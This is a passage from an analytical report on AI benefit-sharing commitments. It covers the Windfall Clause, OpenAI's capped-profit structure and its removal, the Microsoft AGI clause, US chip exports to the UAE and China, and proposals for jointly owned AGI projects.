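The best-designed of these promises have not been tested. Nobody has drawn on the fuel bank or called in the influenza contracts. Emergencies did test other promises, in 2009 and 2021, and the givers served their own people first and shared what was left.

A stockpile set up in advance gives the strongest protection, because the supplier hands over the goods while that is still easy. This worked for uranium because it keeps for decades and operators know which kind their reactors will need. Nobody could have stockpiled a Covid-19 vaccine in 2019, because none existed yet. AI falls between the two. A country could hold chips and a copy of today's model weights, but both lose value within a few years as better ones appear.

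**Contracts that take effect automatically** leave a company no later chance to reconsider. But they do little to restrain governments, and India's vaccine export ban overrode a valid contract. A company's guarantee of AI access would have the same weakness unless its government had also signed.

**Having several suppliers** rescued Tarapur, and the lack of them crippled COVAX in the spring of 2021. This protection fails if all the suppliers face the same emergency, as vaccine-producing countries did. It would also fail in AI if one developer pulled far ahead, since the others would have nothing comparable to offer.

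Whether these promises were kept seems to have depended mostly on how much the giver had to give up. The fuel bank cost its donors $150 million in total, and by 2022 rich countries gave up very little when they donated surplus vaccine. The duty to finance a seabed mine looked expensive and was dropped before it fell due. Early vaccine doses were the largest sacrifice anyone had promised, since a government that gave them up expected some of its own citizens to die. Advance stocks and automatic contracts help mostly by moving the sacrifice to a time when the giver feels it less.

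A promise of computing power or of access to the best AI systems would probably resemble the early vaccine doses, because other countries would need it most when the leading country was using all its own chips. None of the historical promises had to survive a lasting shift in power. A bad few months at home were enough to make India stop its vaccine shipments in 2021, even though it was no stronger than the year before and still had good reason to want a reputation as a reliable supplier.

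## What AI companies' promises to share have been worth

The promises about vaccines and uranium came from governments or depended on them. AI companies have made their own promises, mostly to share wealth they had not yet earned. A company gives up almost nothing on the day it makes such a promise. The useful evidence is what happened to these promises as the money came closer, and most of it comes from OpenAI.

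### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed design is the contract proposed by O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) in *The Windfall Clause*. An AI firm would promise part of any profits larger than any firm has ever made to an organisation that would distribute the money. The payment depends on the firm's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of every country. In the paper's illustrative schedule, the firm owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of world output, 1 per cent of profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of world output, 20 per cent of those between 1 and 10 per cent, and half of anything above.

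World output is now roughly $120 trillion. A firm that earned 2 per cent of it in one year would owe about a tenth of its profit:

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| From 1% to 2% | $1,200 billion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Total | $2,400 billion | | $250.8 billion |

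Because each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket, the firm always keeps more when it earns more. Even a firm whose profits equalled the world's entire output would owe less than 47 per cent of them. In the race model of Bova and colleagues, a pledge of half left the winner well short of full safety, so a schedule like this would only partly calm a race.

The 1 per cent bracket raises little money, but O'Keefe and colleagues want firms to start paying early. A firm that has paid small sums for years would find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound, and the distributor would gain practice while the stakes were low. A few of the largest technology companies now make profits above 0.1 per cent of world output and would already owe something, such as $300 million on a profit of $150 billion. Even the most profitable company is several hundred billion dollars short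 of 1 per cent of world output, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on the risks of AI.

Directors have a duty to their shareholders, so O'Keefe and colleagues had to show that directors may lawfully promise such sums. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts allow gifts that are reasonable and that directors believe will serve the company. Judges have looked to the tax code to decide what is reasonable, and it let companies deduct gifts of up to 10 per cent of their taxable income. The firm in the table would give slightly more than that.

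O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when the company was valued at only $100 million. He exercised them in 2012 and 2013 for more than $5.3 billion. The options were probably a fair reward when the board granted them, even though that sum would look like an absurd salary in hindsight.

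*The Windfall Clause* estimates the cost of such a promise for a firm in 2019 with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it earned that much, the firm would owe $488 billion a year. Adjusted for the 1 per cent chance and discounted at 10 per cent a year, the promise has a present cost of about $650 million. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave roughly two thirds of that amount that year. In return for making the promise, the firm might find it easier to attract staff and customers, and governments might be less inclined to seize its profits.

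By the same arithmetic, firms become less willing to sign as a windfall gets closer and more likely. If the payments were five years away and the odds were even, the promise would cost about $1.4 trillion, which directors would struggle to call reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues recognise that a firm with a clear prospect of a windfall is less likely to sign, and describe the project as time-sensitive.

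O'Keefe and colleagues also consider how a signatory might avoid paying. The contract could count subsidiaries' profits. If a firm sold its AI to a company that had not signed, the price would count as profit and the firm would owe a share of it. Competitors that had not signed could still offer investors a better return. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore suggest that signatories pay in shares instead of cash, so that they could offer new investors a prior claim on profits.

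O'Keefe and colleagues have no full answer for a firm that is too strong to sue. A firm that owed these sums would be "one of the most powerful agents in the world" and might bribe or threaten judges and lawmakers. They suggest choosing courts with a wide reach, giving the distributor an ownership stake, and giving it access to any AI that would help the firm in a lawsuit. A stake could help if the distributor received it early, but access to the AI would depend on the firm keeping another promise. They say they are not very confident that firms should adopt the clause.

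No leading AI company appears to have signed one. OpenAI helped fund the research, but it had already made a different promise about its profits.

### OpenAI's limit on investors' returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2019 it announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing power, and set up a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and everything above that would belong to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI expected to create far more value than it would owe its investors, and to set lower limits in later rounds.

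The terms included some protection for the non-profit. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the company's mission came first, even if this cost them some or all of their stake. Only board members without a financial stake could vote on payouts. OpenAI warned that it might change the arrangement as the world changed.

OpenAI negotiated its profit cap separately with each later investor, according to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, an online forum post. Altman said in 2021 that the cap had fallen to a single-digit multiple of the investment, apparently for new investors. In 2023 two publications reported that the caps would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, a change that OpenAI had not acknowledged when the post appeared. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment becomes 619 times after ten years. An investment that was below its cap in 2025 and then grew by less than 20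 per cent a year would never reach it.

OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and most of the board had gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run a company whose staff and computing power could move elsewhere.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that it would remove its cap on investors' returns, which was beginning to matter to its earliest backers. Fortune (2025) reported that the company was then worth $300 billion, so an investor who had bought in at a valuation of $3 billion would have been close to the 100-fold limit on paper, before allowing for the new shares issued since.

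Altman's main reason was that demand for AI had exceeded OpenAI's expectations, and a more conventional structure would make it easier to raise money and buy other companies. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, had made part of a planned investment of up to $40 billion conditional on a restructuring. In a letter to staff, Altman also argued that a cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but no longer did now that there were many strong companies.

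The argument about competition is weak. If competition prevents any company from earning a windfall, the cap costs investors nothing. Removing it benefits them only if OpenAI makes extraordinary profits, which is the case the cap was written for. The argument about capital is stronger, because an investor who can buy uncapped shares in a competitor will want better terms from a company with a cap. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw this problem for firms that signed a Windfall Clause.

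OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the company's value passes a milestone. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the restructuring, points out that the non-profit gave up its right to all profits above the cap, and that the warrant's value is unspecified. Before the restructuring, the non-profit's ordinary stake was about 2 per cent, according to reporting from 2023.

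Suppose that the limits of all investors and employees added up to $1 trillion, a figure chosen only for illustration. Leaving out the warrant, the non-profit would have received:

| Total that OpenAI ever pays its owners | Under the cap | With 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $10 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $20 billion | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1,020 billion | $520 billion |
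| $10 trillion | $9,020 billion | $2,600 billion |

The new terms are better for the non-profit if OpenAI becomes a very successful company, but worse if total payouts exceed about $1.3 trillion. If the limits had kept rising by 20 per cent a year, this threshold would have risen to about $8 trillion after ten years.

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presented this as a gain, writing in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the Foundation now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives". Bargaining theory gives this some support, since a share received before a power shift is worth more than a promise due afterwards. But most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, and it has spent little of it so far. It has committed $25 billion, about a fifth of its holding, to curing diseases and helping society cope with AI, but WTOP reported that the commitment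 had no time frame. The Foundation's percentage stake in OpenAI has probably shrunk as the company has sold shares to new investors.

The cap failed partly because investors, employees and the company, who all had to consent to its removal, would gain from removing it. The non-profit stood to lose its claim on a windfall, but its board also controlled the company that wanted the money. Humanity, the intended beneficiary, was not a party to the agreement, and only the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states, could act on its behalf. They negotiated with OpenAI for months, and the final terms were better than those in earlier proposals. According to Not For Private Gain, an earlier plan would have given the non-profit a stake rumoured to be worth $30 billion.

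The attorneys general probably also helped save a promise that OpenAI made to its competitors. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The earlier plan would have dropped this commitment by default. The promise survives, but OpenAI decides for itself whether another project qualifies.

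### The clause about AGI in Microsoft's contract

OpenAI's second promise was that if it built AGI, Microsoft would have no commercial rights to it and the non-profit would be free to decide how to use it. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and became the preferred partner for selling OpenAI's technology short of AGI, Fortune (2019) reported. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman saw no conflict between the deal and the company's mission, because licensing some early systems would pay for the work on AGI.

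The difficulty was to agree on when AGI had arrived. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the wording through successive agreements:

| Date | How the parties would know that AGI had arrived | Effect on Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work | No rights to AGI |
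| 2023 | OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion | No rights to AGI |
| October 2025 | OpenAI would declare it and an independent panel of experts would verify it | Exclusive rights would end, but Microsoft could use models and products until 2032 |
| April 2026 | The question no longer affects the contract | Non-exclusive rights to models and products until 2032 |

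The 2023 definition, which became public only in December 2024, tied the clause to the profit cap. Microsoft was one of the investors whose profits were capped, so it would lose its rights only once OpenAI could pay it everything it was due. This protected Microsoft against a premature announcement, but it also made the test depend on how much the systems could earn instead of what they could do.

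By 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure. *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Microsoft received 27 per cent of the company in the negotiations and access to its technology, including AGI models, until 2032. From then on, if AGI had arrived, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive position and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, but kept its access to the models. The deal therefore ended OpenAI's promise to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence six months before the clause itself was removed.

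In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they removed both from the deal. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). The share is 20 per cent, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, and total payments are now capped at an undisclosed amount.

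Microsoft gave simplicity, flexibility and predictability as the reasons. OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since it could now sell through any cloud provider. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an advisory firm, Microsoft had hinted that it might dispute OpenAI's agreement to buy computing capacity from Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Both companies had reason to avoid a lawsuit, and also an argument over whether AGI had arrived, since tens of billions of dollars depended on the answer. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026).

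The new terms are easier to enforce because they depend on a fixed date, 2032. The Windfall Clause has the same advantage, since accountants can measure profits and world output far more easily than experts can recognise AGI. But the original clause reserved the most valuable technology for a body that was supposed to act for everyone, while its replacements divide that technology between two companies and their customers.

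### Pledges at Anthropic and elsewhere

Anthropic has never limited its investors' returns, but Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He also wrote that employees had promised to donate shares worth billions of dollars, and that the company had committed to matching those donations. The sums could be very large, but the donors choose the causes, and no country or rival company could demand a payment.

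Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no financial stake in the company and can appoint a majority of its board. The trust gives outsiders some decision rights but no income. The trustees could face the same difficulty as OpenAI's board did in 2023 if they opposed both staff and investors.

Smaller pledges have a better record. When Google went public in 2004, it said it would give its foundation about 1 per cent of its equity and profits in some form, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that it followed through the next year. Google could easily afford this, and it acted before anyone had a reason to reconsider.

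A government may also refuse a company's money. O'Keefe and colleagues describe Union Minière, a Belgian company whose mines in the Congo supplied uranium for the first atomic bombs. It made so much money that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor declined because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

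### Public ownership in the United States

American politicians have begun to propose laws that would make AI companies share their gains. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50 per cent on the stock of the largest AI companies, paid in shares. The shares would go into a public fund worth almost $7 trillion, overseen by an independent commission (Cappelletti 2026, *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*). The fund would pay for health care, education and housing, and make direct payments. An initial dividend of 5 per cent would give everyone in the country about $1,000 a year, and the commission could block company decisions that would harm the public (McNeal 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*).

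According to Hale (2026), in *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us*, Sanders argues that the companies built their systems from other people's work and describes the plan as reclaiming what they stole. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that the government would gain major control over the companies and a strong incentive never to let them fail. That incentive matters for an AI race because a government that owned half of its leading laboratories would lose money whenever it slowed them down, although its commission would also have the power to slow them.

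Other proposals are much smaller. OpenAI has reportedly offered a public stake of up to 5 per cent. At the company's October 2025 valuation of about $500 billion, that would be worth up to $25 billion, or a one-time sum of roughly $75 for each American. President Trump has also shown interest in public stakes, and in 2025 his administration acquired about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel.

Sanders's bill would avoid two weaknesses of the voluntary promises. Companies would hand over the shares before they had earned a windfall, and the recipient would be a government that is still much stronger than any of them. But the $7 trillion is an estimate based on market prices, so the dividend would fall if investors lost faith in AI. Congress has not passed the bill, and a later Congress could spend the fund or sell the shares.

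None of these proposals gives anything to people abroad. Americans are about 4 per cent of the world's population, so if the fund in Sanders's bill paid its 5 per cent dividend to everyone alive, each person would receive about $43 a year instead of $1,000. No American bill includes worldwide shareholding, though some designs for a joint AI project do, and the Future of Life Institute has been studying a Windfall Trust that would belong to everyone born on earth.

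Public ownership might even make matters worse for a rival government. Patell and Guest warned that foreign governments may already assume that American AI companies work closely with Washington. If the American state owned half of each company and could overrule its directors, Beijing would have little reason to distinguish the company's lead from the state's.

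## Offers of money, chips and AI access between states

Since 2025, governments have traded chips, remote access to data centres and promises of cooperation, often changing the terms, but none has yet offered a foreign rival a share of its AI companies' profits. Researchers had already worked out what a leading state could give away and what it might ask for in return.

### What a leading state could give

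*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Dennis, Manning, Clare and colleagues, sorts the possible transfers into resources, access and profits, and gives three motives for making them. Some people want faster growth in poorer countries, others want those countries to have a say in developing the technology, and leading states want allies. Each kind of transfer has its own costs and dangers:

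| | Resources | Access | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes hands | Computing power, skilled people, data, knowledge of training methods | Use of finished systems over the internet, or weights to download | Cash, company shares or grants from a global fund |
| Aim it serves best | Technological independence | Growth and better public services | Whatever the recipient chooses |
| Main cost to the giver | Chips and engineers leave the leading developers, which may slow them down | Subsidies and running costs | Money that voters or shareholders want to keep |
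| Main security risk | Recipients could build dangerous systems, and more competitors could join the race | Misuse, and no way to recall published weights | Small, though money can buy chips |

A single resource is often of little use without the others. A country with donated chips still needs engineers, and by one count only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. AI access requires a reliable internet connection, which about a third of the world's people lack. It also has to be affordable. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries.

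Sharing profits avoids most of these problems, but rich countries have a poor record of giving money to poorer ones. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income for foreign aid. The sums for AI are smaller still. America's export bank financed less than $8 million of AI purchases by poorer countries between 2020 and September 2023.

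### Sharing in return for restraint

Two essays from 2024 proposed that the leader in AI should use its gains to end the race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested in *Situational Awareness* that the United States and its allies should build superintelligence first, then offer other countries, including undemocratic ones, its peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules. A few months later, Amodei proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies should gain clear military superiority through AI and share its benefits with every country that backed them, so that eventually even their worst adversaries would do better to accept the bargain than to keep competing.

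Both men compared their offers to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that gave countries civilian nuclear technology on condition that they did not use it for weapons. But the United States started that programme when it could no longer expect a monopoly, whereas these offers come from a side that has already won. The other states would accept because they had no better choice, and they would then have to trust the winner to keep its word. An offer like this does little to calm a rival in the years before anyone has won, when it can still attack or sabotage the leading project.

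*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay from the same year, considers what the United States could buy by sharing earlier, and describes two uses:

- **Building a coalition.** Countries would adopt safety rules and keep dangerous systems from spreading. Shared benefits would make up for the burden of regulation, as Cullen O'Keefe had suggested in a proposal called *Chips for Peace*.
- **Protecting a lead.** With a secure lead, American developers could afford to slow down for safety work. Taiwan and other suppliers would get money and military protection in return for chips and help with sanctions. Competitors would get AI systems designed for defence if they stopped their riskiest development and did not steal American model weights.

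The essay distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which makes the recipient stronger relative to the giver. Money and supervised access to a model are usually benefit sharing, while a real vote on how to use the best systems is power sharing. Benefits alone probably would not persuade China to stop developing very advanced AI, because the United States could later withdraw them and leave China with nothing. The distinction is loose, since a very large gift that can't be taken back also gives the recipient power.

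For the near term, *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends building a record of kept promises, letting inspectors check compliance, and moving in stages that either side can reverse. For example, China might halt its programme without dismantling it, so that it could restart if the Americans broke the deal. The essay concedes that these methods may fail once a leading state can break its commitments with almost no consequences, and it does not solve that problem.

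Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology could make a race worse. A state far behind may see no point in competing until shared technology brings it close enough to try. They cite work by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe on this effect, and suggest that agreements should include checks on how the recipient develops AI.

### The objection from dependence

A government that accepts AI as a gift may find it hard to refuse the giver's later demands. Dennis and colleagues describe how a country might come to depend on a foreign AI system in its hospitals, schools and tax offices, and the owner could then threaten to switch it off unless the country changed some unrelated policy. A leading state could also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then present easing the restriction as generosity. Even sincere safety conditions, such as monitoring how a country uses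 donated computing power, limit that country's freedom to pursue its own aims.

Refusing the gift does not make a poor country independent, because it will probably use foreign AI anyway, with even less say over the terms. The objection about dependence is therefore strongest against deals in which a country makes a lasting concession in return for something it can suddenly lose. It is much weaker against cash or help with electricity and internet cables, which Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with.

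### The American rule that never took effect

In its last days in office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips. Eighteen close allies could buy them almost freely, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out. Most other countries faced limits, which could rise if they or their companies met security standards. *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* explains that buyers who accepted the safeguards were to get the most advanced American models and the large groups of chips needed to train them. The rule also restricted exports of certain model weights.

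Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025. That month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and American allies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department submitted a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it two weeks later (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). On 19 November 2026, the department repealed most of the original rule, including the control on model weights.

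So for eighteen months the rule existed but nobody enforced it. In May 2026 officials had to clarify that an older restriction still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026). The scheme was a domestic regulation and other countries had signed nothing, so a government that had tightened its security to qualify for more chips would have had no claim when the offer disappeared.

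### Chips for the Gulf

The Trump administration has preferred deals with single countries. In May 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building Stargate UAE, a computing cluster that will draw one gigawatt of power, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The cluster is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus, and the first 200 megawatts should start running in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

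In July 2026 the US Commerce Department moved the UAE into a group of favoured countries, mainly NATO members and other allies. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only member of the group outside the international export-control agreements. The UAE government, G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can now receive advanced AI chips without a licence. So can Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and several other American companies that operate there. Saudi Arabia, which also has large data centre plans, is not in the group.

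In return, the UAE renewed its promise to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. The department also cited Emirati help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February. The deal is the closest any government has come to the coalition strategy in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, although the United States was rewarding a military and commercial partner and did not ask for a halt to AI development. Dennis and colleagues had listed the UAE among the countries whose companies were trying to reach the frontier, so the chips may also help a future competitor.

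Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the member of the Emirati royal family behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of a Trump family cryptocurrency company, and pointed to reported concerns that sensitive technology could reach China. Mattone (2026) reports in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that critics also fear G42 could rent its computing power to Beijing, and that G42 must "become American" within nine months.

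G42 and Core42 will lose their approved status on 6 April 2027 unless the American government acts, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce upgrades the UAE to favorable export control status*. The chips already in Abu Dhabi would stay there, but G42 would need permission for any more. The Gulf states also depend heavily on a single supplier, Nvidia. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) describes how turmoil at the company, whose chief executive Jensen Huang resigned in November 2026, could complicate Emirati and Saudi plans.

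### Selling chips to China

The United States has also sold chips to its main rival. The terms changed at least seven times in under two years:

| Date | Change | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | No more licences for sales of advanced chips to China | Washington |
| August 2025 | Nvidia and AMD can resume sales of weaker AI chips, and pay the American government 15% of the revenue | Washington |
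| December 2025 | Nvidia can sell its stronger H200 chip to approved customers, at 25% | Washington |
| January 2026 | Officials judge applications case by case, where they had presumed refusal | Washington |
| During 2026 | China first blocks the H200, then admits small quantities | Beijing |
| 17 November 2026 | Nvidia says it has stopped shipping the chips | Nvidia |
| 19 November 2026 | Foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale need a licence for American chips | Washington |

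BigGo Finance's *Nvidia Discloses That Revenue-Sharing Demand for China Chips Once Reached 50%* (2026) summarises a transcript in which Huang described the bargaining to a congressional committee. President Trump first asked for 50 per cent, Huang suggested 15, and Trump later settled on 25, which Huang accepted. Huang said that Nvidia had never before paid the government a percentage of its revenue. The government collects the 25 per cent as a tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, pass through the United States on their way to China.

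This revenue share divides income between an American company and its own government. China pays for its chips like any other customer, and the reported terms do not require it to slow its AI development, so the arrangement resembles an export tax more than a side payment to a rival. It might still have eased the rivalry a little, since each country would have had something to lose by ending it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of the licensed chips in the three months to 25 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), so the American government's 25% share came to roughly $600 million.

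China was a reluctant buyer. The Commerce Department licensed nearly 580,000 H200s for about ten companies, but in July an American official told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (*US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026)). By then the Chinese government was issuing its own import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the American licences allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. By November several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and around 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong. Nvidia's $2.4 billion works out to only $4,000 for each waiting chip, far below the price of an H200, so the company had presumably been paid for a small part of them. Nvidia did not say why it had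 stopped its shipments or whether it would resume them.

Beijing restricted the chips because it wants to depend less on American technology, even though Chinese companies are short of computing power. China is strong enough to act on its objection to dependence. A concession can alarm the state that makes it and still fail to satisfy the state that receives it. Washington worried that the chips would make China stronger, while Beijing worried that relying on them would make it weaker later.

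Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, sold them computing power from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. American officials suspect the company of also diverting chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The November rule applies to data centres that provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 750 H200s would supply. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence or face future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned.

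The new rule took effect on the day that Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) but left their disputes over chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). Three days earlier, Trump had suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, fear of retaliation temporarily protected China's access, although no contract guaranteed it.

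### China's offers

China has made its offers mostly to countries outside the contest. According to Dennis and colleagues, its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative made "shared benefits" one of three basic principles and promised poorer countries AI products and help with infrastructure. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, possibly based in Shanghai. Xi again promoted cooperation on AI before the Shenzhen summit (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). None of these promises includes a specific amount that a recipient could claim. The United States made a small but more specific offer in 2024, pledging $100 million through a partnership to widen access to AI.

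DeepSeek and other Chinese companies publish the weights of their models for free, and anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep using it whatever the Chinese government later decides. The companies do this mainly to win users, and they could stop publishing new models at any time.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and promises simpler licences for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according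 to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). If the government adopts the draft unchanged, foreigners will find it easier to use China's most sensitive systems remotely than to run them on their own machines, and China can cut off remote use.

### What the recipient holds

The deals leave their recipients with very different things when relations go wrong:

| What the recipient has | Case | Who can end it | What remains afterwards |
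|---|---|---|---|
| Remote use of chips or models | Chinese companies renting chips in Malaysia | The owner, or the government that licenses the chips | Nothing, apart from models already trained |
| Chips on its own soil | G42's data centres in Abu Dhabi | The supplier or its government, but only for future deliveries | Several years of use, without new chips |
| Model weights | Published Chinese models | Nobody, once the recipient has a copy | A working system that gradually falls behind |
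| Money | No such offer between AI rivals so far | The giver, until it pays | Whatever the recipient has bought or kept out of the giver's reach |

A country may prefer chips to AI access because the owner of an AI system can cut off access. Suppose that using the system is worth 1 a year to the country, and that the discount factor is 0.9, as in the earlier bargaining examples. Permanent access is worth 10, but access is worth 2.7 if the owner has a 30 per cent chance of cutting it off each year after the first. Chips that provide the same service for five years and then wear out are worth 4.1, whatever the supplier does. The country should therefore prefer the chips if it puts the yearly risk of losing access above about 16 per cent. The terms on which China could buy American chips have changed several times a year, so a Chinese planner would probably put the risk higher.

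A supplier keeps more control when it offers access to a model than when it exports chips. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can monitor how a foreign customer uses it, refuse dangerous requests and stop the service during a crisis. Once chips are abroad, the customer can use them to train its own systems or for military work. Handing over the weights of a leading model would be worse still for the supplier, because the recipient would immediately get what the leader had spent years and billions of dollars developing. More durable transfers strengthen the rival more, and Fearon's work on concessions showed that a stronger rival can demand more next time.

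Money only partly avoids this trade-off. A rival that can use it to buy chips or hire engineers also gains strength, though more slowly. If export controls prevent the rival from buying chips, the money is safer to give but worth less to a government that wants its own AI.

A supplier can compromise by sharing older technology. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests offering models one to three generations behind the best, or slowing the recipient's access. The H200 deal was similar, since Nvidia could not sell China its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. Older technology is still useful to the recipient, and it changes the balance of power less than the newest would. But it also keeps the recipient behind, so a government that fears losing the race may not agree to stop in exchange for it.

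The United States has made its most durable transfers to a friendly country that had not threatened to race it. China received older chips under terms that could change within months. Bills in the Senate would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, adding another body that could stop a sale, and would require the Commerce Department to track where chips end up. A rival that doubts the leader's promises needs a share it can keep, but it is also the recipient the leader least wants to strengthen. Gradual deliveries could ease this problem, as could technical limits on what the chips can do, if both sides trusted them.

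## Designs for a jointly owned AI project

A country that fears losing its chips or its access to AI might prefer to own part of the project that builds the technology. No government or company has set up a jointly owned project able to build AGI, but four designs are detailed enough to compare.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a single global laboratory and a ban on advanced AI development elsewhere. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has planned a European laboratory modelled on CERN, most fully in *Building CERN for AI*. The philosopher William MacAskill prefers a coalition of democracies modelled on Intelsat, and sets out its terms in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave development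 to companies but let people and governments worldwide buy shares in them.

| | MAGIC | European CERN for AI | Intelsat for AGI | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any state that signs the treaty | EU states and like-minded countries | Nine founding countries, and others that buy in | Anyone who buys shares |
| Who pays | Member states | The EU, member states and companies | Members, in proportion to their equity | Investors |
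| Who votes | Not specified | The board of an EU body | Governments, in proportion to equity | Shareholders, with more votes for some shares |
| Who receives returns | All members, "equitably" | Participating governments and businesses | Owners, plus countries that accept the rules | Shareholders |
| Ban on outside development | Yes, worldwide | No | Yes for members, and outsiders lose benefits if they break it | No, though the host state may hinder competitors |
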